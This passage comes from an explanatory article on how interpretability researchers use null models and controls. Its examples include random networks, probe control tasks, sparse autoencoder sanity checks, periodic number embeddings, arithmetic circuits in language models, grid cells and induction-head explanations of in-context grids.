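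*Dead Salmons* argues that the evidence often fails to single out one explanation, and that results like these reflect this wider problem. The explanations a researcher considers may all be too simple to fit the network, or so flexible that many incompatible ones fit. With limited data, the chosen explanation can change from sample to sample. The network may also contain two parts that can each produce the behaviour alone. In the paper's example, two internal units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on, so keeping just one of them, whichever it is, reproduces the behaviour. A random network would be unlikely to match either explanation, so the significance test can't choose between them.

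### Control tasks

An older check randomises the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a successful probe extracts linguistic structure from a representation or learns the task on its own. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

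| Probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence because it can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

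Later papers criticised this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real tags depend on context while the random ones don't. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on the control task. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that success with random labels needn't come from the probe alone.

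Control tasks are most informative when they test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can recognise position. Another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they were using information other than position.

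### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder splits each activation vector into a few features from a large learned list. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and researchers hope each one corresponds to a recognisable concept. Because the lists are long, researchers often ask a language model to describe every feature and then score the descriptions automatically.

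In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged from each description whether highlighted words had activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

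The researchers also tried a version that kept the trained weights but replaced each word's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Its scores were close to chance. This suggests that the readable features of random networks depend on consistent structure in the input. Heap and colleagues give a simple reason why that structure could survive. If an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ equal to zero, then

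$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sum of the same few features with new directions. In small simulations, random networks with ReLUs also seemed to make the sparse structure sharper. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect matters more in transformers.

Random networks mostly gave features that responded to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as they should if they represent more abstract concepts. The automated scores of trained and random networks also overlapped less in small models, and earlier researchers had found that trained networks gave clearly better features for chess games. So a high score isn't enough to show learning, but other measurements of the same features may be.

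Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were more common than others, to a realistic degree, four popular autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

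On a real language model, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used features to edit the model's answers. The small gaps are striking, but the smallest came mostly from a baseline that still learned a lot. Its feature directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole vector, which is large given that two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

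When the directions were completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. In another design, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The score on the single-feature test hardly changed at one setting, perhaps because some of the tens of thousands of random directions will match a concept by chance. A good score on that test is therefore especially poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

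### Choosing what to randomise

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the null model. An AI-driven system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses, mostly about scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. One was that scGPT's gene vectors form loops. In lung tissue, the vectors contained significantly more loops than shuffled ones in 11 of 12 layers. The shuffling randomly reassigned each coordinate's values among the genes, which destroys every relationship between the coordinates.

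A harder comparison linked each gene to its nearest neighbours and then rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links per gene. None of the 24 tests was significant, so the amount of looping is not unusual for a network with that many links per gene. The original loops could still be meaningful, because rewiring may create loops of its own by connecting distant genes.

Another hypothesis was that a distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes would help identify pairs in which one gene regulates the other. The distance improved the score by 0.017. But genes active in the same cells also tend to have similar vectors, and when Kendiukhov matched pairs on this, the improvement fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of three tissues.

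About 27 of the 141 findings survived their main null model, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison, which used the highest threshold from any of the null models. None of the study's null models was an untrained scGPT, which might produce the loops too. Their absence after shuffling therefore doesn't prove Kendiukhov's claim that scGPT must have created them.

*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) studies networks trained to solve differential equations, and tests whether their hidden layers represent the separate terms of the equation. It uses null models that test the effect of training directly. Shuffling a term's values across space and time was useless as a null model, because every smooth quantity tested passed easily, and even a random network computes smooth functions of position and time.

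Patil and colleagues used five untrained networks and a set of networks trained on other equations as null networks. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a linear probe recovered the diffusion term from the trained network with an $R^2$ of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks scored below 0.08. They then made five predictions about three new equations before training networks on them, and all five held. These results are good evidence that learning a particular equation produces the pattern, because any general effects of training would also appear in the networks trained on other equations.

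*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses a similar pair of comparisons to test how well small language models predict human brain responses. Comparing trained models with random-weight ones tests whether training improves the predictions beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitted readout achieve without it. The main comparison is between models trained in the same way, some on stories and others on code.

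| Null model | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Coordinates shuffled between points | The coordinates are unrelated to each other |
| Labels shuffled between points | The method would do as well with arbitrary labels |
| Pairs matched on a known influence | That influence accounts for the result |
| All weights random | The inputs and architecture are enough |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The embeddings are enough |
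| Same architecture, trained on another task | Training on anything would do |

The scale of the random weights matters too. When Heap and colleagues gave each random matrix the same mean and variance as the trained one, the results were closer to the trained model's than when they used Pythia's actual starting weights. A researcher who compares the trained model only with its starting weights may mistake the effect of larger weights for learned structure.

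### Higher harmonics in a curve detector

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that each detect curves at a particular range of orientations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that groups directions into blocks, and found a single 16-dimensional block that responds to curves at every orientation. They rotated an artificial curve through 1,800 orientations $\theta$ and split the block's response into waves:

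$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_k \big(a_k\cos k\theta + b_k\sin k\theta\big).$$

The first harmonic, $k = 1$, traces an ordinary circle. The second repeats every 180°, so it has the same value at opposite orientations, and the third repeats every 120°.

A sum of waves can fit any response, including noise, so Fel and colleagues tested how much of the higher harmonics would appear by chance. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced everything else with noise of the same total strength, and passed the result through the same block. They did this 200 times.

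| Harmonic | Share of variance, real response | Share of variance, null model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The second and third harmonics were 470 and 314 times as strong as in the null model. Their shares were even larger in the activations before the block, at 25.9% and 16.8%, so the tool didn't create these harmonics.

The size of the ratios depends partly on the number of orientations. In the null model, noise accounts for 34.4% of the variance, spread evenly over about 900 harmonics, or about 0.04% each. With 180 orientations there would be about 90 harmonics, and the first ratio would be about 47 instead of 470, which is still far too large for noise to explain.

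But this noise varies independently from one orientation to the next, while the network's response to a slowly turning curve is presumably smooth. Smooth responses have most of their variance in slow waves anyway, and the measured shares fall steadily from 59% to 7%. A harder test would use noise as smooth as the real response, as with the PCA arcs. Fel and colleagues have shown that the harmonics are present in InceptionV1's response to curves. To show that training produced them, they would also need to measure the harmonics in copies of InceptionV1 with random weights.

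### Learned structure that the network may not use

A pattern can beat every random network and still have no effect on the output. Suppose the output is $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden vector and $v$ is a fixed list of weights. If training separates the six groups along a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, then moving a vector any distance along $u$ leaves the output unchanged:

$$v\cdot(h + tu) = v\cdot h.$$

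The silhouette could be 0.9, with $p = 0.01$ against 99 random networks, even if the network does not use the groups, because the test measures only the hidden vectors. Training might leave such groups behind from an earlier stage when the network needed them, as Zhong and colleagues suspect of the faint companion circles in their modular addition network.

A trained network may depend on a pattern even if random networks show it too. If the inputs already come in six kinds, random weights will preserve the groups, and the trained network may well use them to produce its answers. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden vectors and measure the effect on the output. They also need suitable controls, because causal methods can give plausible explanations of random networks too.

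## Checking whether the pattern comes from the data or the experimenter's choices

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that training produced a pattern, but the pattern may already exist in the training data, or the researchers may have built it into the task through choices such as the output targets. Both possibilities have led to disputes, one about periodic number representations in language models and one about hexagonal "grid cells" in networks that track position.

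### Fourier spikes in number embeddings

Language models represent numbers partly with waves, as small networks trained on modular addition do. Llama 3 has a single token for each number $n$ from 0 to 999 and learns an embedding $e(n)$ for each. Researchers take a Fourier transform across the embeddings in order of $n$. A spike at period 10 means that some part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

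*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system it examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. Replacing each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in the training text produced the same spikes without any model. People presumably write round numbers more often than their neighbours, so the counts rise and fall every ten.

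Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several models on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, including a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a newer kind of recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older kind). They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing among $T$ possible remainders:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

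| System | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | $\kappa$, remainder after dividing by 2 | $\kappa$, remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM | yes | about 0 | about 0 |
| Number counts alone | yes | about 0 | about 0 |

A $\kappa$ of 85% for ten remainders means the probe classified the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, so ranking the models by spike height would have put them in the wrong order.

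However, a low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The transformer scored only 63.5% for remainders after dividing by 5, even though a number's last digit determines this remainder. Converting the last-digit probe's answers into remainders would give a $\kappa$ of at least 84%. A direct probe does worse because it has to use a single linear score for both numbers ending in 1 and numbers ending in 6, even if their embeddings are far apart.

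### Why a spike is not enough

The mathematics explains how the LSTM can have large spikes and unreadable remainders. Sort $N$ numbers into $T$ equal groups by their remainder $r$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding in a group and $\mu$ the overall average. Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2,$$

where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics. The power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are. It doesn't depend on how widely the numbers scatter within each group, but a probe's accuracy does.

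Their theorem has two parts. The first is that if $\Phi_T$ is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance. This holds for logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, because its best fit is then to ignore the embedding. It is slightly too strong for linear probes in general. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but calling negative embeddings "even" and positive ones "odd" is right four times out of six.

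The second part is that a large $\Phi_T$ is compatible with accuracy as close to chance as we like. The proof builds one-dimensional embeddings of the form

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm,$$

where $m$ is how many times $T$ goes into $n$. Take $T = 5$, the numbers 0 to 24, and $A = 1$. The number 13 is two fives and a remainder of 3, so $e(13) = 3 + 2B$.

| $n$ | Remainder | $e(n)$ with $B = 0.1$ | $e(n)$ with $B = 10$ |
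|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 13 | 3 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 14 | 4 | 4.2 | 24 |

The group averages are 1 apart in both versions, so $\Phi_5 = 50$ in both. A linear classifier with five classes can cut the line into at most five stretches and assign one class to each. With $B = 0.1$, this gives perfect accuracy because numbers with the same remainder are grouped together. For example, all those with remainder 3 lie between 3.0 and 3.4. With $B = 10$, the remainders repeat in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 along the line, and the best linear classifier gets 9 of the 25 numbers right.

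In such a small example, $B = 10$ also creates a steep upward trend, which puts more power into the neighbouring frequencies than there is at period 5, so a plot would not show a spike. A longer list can have both a spike and poor accuracy. With 1,000 numbers, $A = 1$ and $B = 0.5$, the power at period 5 is about 100 times that of its neighbours. But each group spans a range of about 100 and the averages of adjacent groups are only 1 apart, so the best linear classifier is right 20.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

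The LSTM's embeddings have the same problem in many dimensions, because the periodic signal lies along directions in which the numbers also vary a lot for other reasons. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, raised the LSTM's $\kappa$ from chance to 85% for telling odd numbers from even ones and to 39% for identifying last digits.

### What the text and the tokenizer contribute

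To find out which features of the text matter, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data or restricted which tokens could interact.

| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
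| Numbers exchanged for a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn at random, with the original frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in every condition, including the final one, so number frequencies are enough to produce them. But frequencies alone don't make the last digit readable. That requires training data in which particular numbers appear near particular words and near other numbers.

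The numeral system and the tokenizer also affect the pattern. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into pieces of at most three digits, so each piece of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, ignoring carries. These models developed clear spikes, and probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number was a single token, the sums did not wrap around in this way. The spikes then varied with the seed and the training method, and the probes stayed near chance.

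A model trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues attribute the base-16 result to 16 having no way to be split into factors with no common divisor. That explanation is incomplete, because whether a base-16 sum is odd or even still depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even. But the base-15 result is good evidence that the periods 2, 5 and 10 are prominent because people write numbers in base 10, not because they are best for addition in general.

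### A circle of months from word counts

Language models also tend to place the months of the year around a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If words $i$ and $j$ have frequencies $P_i$ and $P_j$, and occur together with frequency $P_{ij}$, their association is

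$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This value is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 if they occur together twice as often as that. Earlier work had shown that simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec learn the leading components of this table.

The association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. As with PCA on points in a repeating order, this makes the leading components waves, which form a circle when plotted against each other. If the association falls by a factor of $e$ every two months, the yearly waves have about two and a half times the variance of the half-yearly ones, so the circle dominates the plot. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Both predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and vectors inside a large language model.

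Karkada and colleagues then deleted every association between months from the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the plot left out "May", which has other meanings). Other words also indicate the season, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". The researchers could recover the order from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

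Removing the obvious source of a pattern from the data may leave the same information elsewhere. The circle of months survived the removal of all sentences that mention two months because information about the calendar was spread across much of the vocabulary. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the network had worked out the calendar for itself.

### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics?

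Periodic features that come from the text could still help a model to add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, which answered sums of numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy after extra training on them. They found slow waves that favour answers of roughly the right size, and fast waves that favour answers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, the slow waves might narrow the answer to between 103 and 112. A wave of period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 8 then leaves only 108.

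To test this account, they removed slow or fast waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both.

| Layers edited | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The types of error support the account as much as the lost accuracy does. With slow waves removed from the feed-forward layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed the answer by 10, 50 or 100. With fast waves removed from the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. General damage to the model would probably not produce two such different kinds of mistake.

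Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more specific mechanism in three larger models that had no extra training. They fitted each number's internal vector with a straight line plus circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix:

$$h_a \approx C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\big]^\top.$$

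"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fits a helix to the models' internal representations of numbers. The helix includes a period of 100, chosen partly because people count in base 10, so the fit includes an assumption about what the model should have learned. The paper also tests whether the fit keeps the information the model needs. In GPT-J, patching in the complete vector for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.3. Patching in only the nine-term helix raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for nine principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

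Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for the sum $a + b$ at the last position in the prompt. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 mostly built it, and later ones turned it into an answer. They take this as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. That step matters because earlier work on modular addition showed that networks can produce a clock's outputs by other means. Their experiments make a good case that the models use helices for the inputs and the sum, but not that the models combine the inputs as a clock does.

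Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already described the process very differently. They looked at the individual neurons that matter most for arithmetic in four models, including GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the model were enough for good performance, and many responded to simple patterns. One neuron is active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers. For 226 − 68, this neuron and many others each slightly raise the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither memorised answers nor a single general algorithm.

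Researchers sorted 91% of the neurons important for arithmetic into types, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies in this range". When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Switching off neurons from several types that fit a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number from types that did not fit. About 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation mattered only for that operation, which is evidence against one general mechanism for all four operations.

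The percentage of neurons the researchers could sort depends on the types they defined. They chose these types after looking at the neurons' activity, and acknowledge that human ideas about arithmetic may have influenced the choice. Switching neurons off gave stronger evidence, because the types predicted which problems the network would then do worse on.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a simple rule, but its activation is also a wave of period 2. A neuron that favours a range of answers gives the same kind of information as a slow wave. For 15 + 93, three rules are enough to identify the answer as 108: it is between 100 and 115, it is even, and it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. One slow wave and two fast ones could describe the same information.

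Researchers still disagree about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe Fourier features as only part of the mechanism and see the neurons as largely independent rules. If the trigonometric account is right, neurons with the same period should work together to produce the angle of the sum.

### Adding months without the month circle

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this kind of organisation in Llama-3.1-8B while studying questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model appears to add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then convert 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle and could answer by moving six steps round it.

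They tested this with activation patching. Copying the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", with accuracy similar to its normal performance on months. Copying from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the months questions, copying into ordinary sums worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too large by 100. States for the sums 3 and 15 also gave different numbers, although both mean March. If the model had calculated on a twelve-month circle, that difference would already have been lost.

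The inputs combine at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final position until layers 22 to 25. The month circle therefore probably does not compute the sum. Even for months, weekdays and hours, the periods that matter are those of base 10, such as 2, 5 and 10.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and switching off the layer's other feed-forward neurons left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with different periods. Within a group, each neuron contributes a small arrow in the same plane, and these add up to an arrow pointing at the sum's position on that group's circle.

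An individual neuron in this system can still look like a heuristic, such as one that responds when an even number and an odd number give an odd sum. But the groups of neurons are more orderly than "bag of heuristics" suggests. The finding covers one layer of one model and leaves out some neurons, which seem to matter mainly when both numbers are large, so it doesn't settle how language models add in general.

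### Grid cells

A grid cell is a neuron in the brain of a rat or other mammal that fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. Neuroscientists suspect that grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately a team at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to do this and reported grid-like units, although Cueva and Wei's grids were often square. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) then offered a mathematical explanation of the hexagons. Networks and brains seemed to have independently arrived at the same solution to the same task.

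In Sorscher and colleagues' networks, the training targets are the activities of simulated place cells rather than pairs of coordinates. Each place cell responds around one location, and the researchers choose the shape of that response. The similarity between the targets at two positions depends only on the distance between them, so waves are the best components for reproducing the targets, just as they are for months. The network does best with the waves that are strongest in the targets.

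Suppose each place cell has a simple bell-shaped response of width $\sigma$. The strength of a wave with wavenumber $k$, or wavelength $2\pi/k$, is then

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2},$$

which is largest at $k = 0$, so no particular grid spacing stands out. Now suppose the researchers subtract a broader bell with twice the variance, so that each place cell has an active centre and a suppressed surround. The strength becomes

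$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma^2k^2},$$

which is zero at $k = 0$ and largest at $k = \sqrt{2\ln 2}/\sigma$, a wavelength of about $5.3\sigma$.

Many waves have this wavelength, one for each direction. Requiring firing rates not to be negative helps to select three of them at 60° to each other. Their sum has peaks of height 3 and troughs only 1.5 deep, so it is easier to keep above zero than a single wave or two perpendicular ones, whose troughs are as deep as their peaks. The three waves form a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about $6.2\sigma$, or 74 cm for $\sigma = 12$ cm, so the experimenter's choice of place cells sets the size of the grid.

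Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained networks with many different designs and settings to see how often grid-like activity appears. They trained more than 11,000 networks, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those had grid-like activity, even when a single grid-like unit was enough to count. The exact share depends on which settings the researchers included, but about four-fifths of all the networks solved the task without grids, which is strong evidence that the task alone doesn't produce them.

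Schaeffer and colleagues argue that grids almost never appear unless researchers choose and fine-tune the output targets to produce them. They add that those targets may not be biologically plausible and that the resulting units lack key properties of real grid cells. For example, an animal's grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, but targets with a single preferred wavelength favour only one spacing.

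The original researchers, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, replied the same month in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the new results agreed with their theory, because grids appeared under the conditions where it predicted them and not elsewhere. In a longer paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they stress the role of non-negative firing and report that their trained networks fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than hand-designed models.

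Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues were not persuaded, and repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that researchers insert the grids separately, through mechanisms unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) reports experiments that cast doubt on the unified theory, and concludes that biological grid cells probably have a different origin.

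Both sides accept that grids appear only under certain conditions, but they disagree about whether those conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or build in the answer. The reply is a fair defence of the theory, since a theory that predicts when grids will be absent is better than one that always predicts them. But it doesn't support the stronger claim that networks develop grids because they need to track position. A version of PCA that allows only non-negative values also produces grids from centre-surround place cells, without a network or any movement. Like Fu and colleagues' number counts, this is a useful null model because it shows how much of the pattern can arise before a network does anything.

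### When inherited structure is useful

A network may depend heavily on a pattern it inherited. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on addition from random weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy on new problems. They then gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model, froze them, and trained the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100%, with consistent results across all five seeds. The network learned to add using the periodic features in those embeddings, even though the features came from ordinary text rather than addition problems. Similarly, a network could use a grid that comes from its training targets when it updates its estimate of position.

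The training data alone doesn't explain the pattern. The transformer and the LSTM were trained on the same text, but a number's last digit could be read only from the transformer's embeddings. Simple word-embedding methods trained on that text scored below 30%. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings also reveal a number's remainders after division by 7 and 9 ($\kappa$ of 84% and 92%), although its last digit doesn't determine either remainder.

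A researcher who credits a network with an invention has to identify the part that the data and targets don't already supply. The month circle in Llama is a poor candidate, because word co-occurrence counts predict it. Llama's use of ordinary addition for months is a better candidate. The training text may well encourage it, since people number the months, but co-occurrence counts don't specify a procedure that adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 into February.

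The most direct check is to change the suspected source and see whether the pattern changes with it. The readable remainders changed in this way when Fu and colleagues switched to base 15. If the toy model has six kinds of input, the researcher could train it again with eight and keep the rest of the task the same. If the model then formed eight groups, the number of groups would have come from the inputs. If it still formed six, the researcher would next have to check whether the six came from the labels or the objective.

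## Testing whether the network uses the structure

It can be hard to show that a network uses a structure. For example, several researchers have intervened on the same language model and reached different conclusions about a grid of words inside it.

### A grid that appears in context

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a 4×4 grid. They generated a list of words by taking a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list and had it predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word could come next, so they defined accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to those neighbours.

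For each of the 16 words, they also averaged the model's internal vectors over the word's recent appearances, then ran PCA on the averages. As the list grew longer, the averages came to form the grid, with neighbouring words side by side.

To measure this without a plot, they used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2.$$

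Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred an "emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well" on the task.

They considered whether the model might simply be copying neighbours from earlier in the list. Their copying baseline is always right about a word that has appeared before and always wrong about a new one. If words are drawn at random from a set of $n$, the chance that a given word has appeared among the first $l$ is

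$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

With 25 words, a baseline that copies a word perfectly after seeing it once would reach 87% accuracy after 50 draws. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, so the researchers rejected the baseline. But this only rules out copying that becomes perfect after one sighting, or after two in a second version of the baseline. A copying mechanism that needs many sightings could improve at the observed rate.

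### Recalling earlier word pairs

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid in the same model and proposed such a mechanism. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the vector of the next word. If "bird" follows "apple", the vector at "bird" then contains information about "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions with that information, finds "bird" and makes "bird" a more likely prediction.

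In a random walk, every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so the circuit can always give a valid answer by recalling earlier pairs, without representing the grid as a whole. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) takes up the separate question of whether circuits like this underlie in-context learning in general.

To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave the model random sequences that repeated themselves and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and ran the grid task on lists of 1,400 words. A model that gave all 16 words equal probability would score about 0.19.

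| Heads switched off | Accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Arditi averaged over four sets of random heads, all from outside both top-32 lists. Without the induction heads, accuracy still improved as the list grew, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

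Switching off the top 32 induction heads left the grid visible in the PCA plot, but switching off the top 32 previous-token heads did not. The model without the induction heads did badly despite its clear grid, so the grid is not enough for good performance. It may still be needed, because the induction heads might have been reading from it. Switching off the previous-token heads can't show whether the grid is necessary, since that damages both the grid and the circuit.

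Arditi's conference abstract states that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, but the ablations don't support a claim that strong. Accuracy stayed above chance in every condition, and showing that heads are necessary doesn't show that they account for all of the performance.

### How mixing neighbours draws a ring

Arditi attributes the grid to previous-token heads mixing each word's vector with the previous word's. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, and over a long walk each of a word's neighbours precedes it about equally often. A word's average vector is then roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

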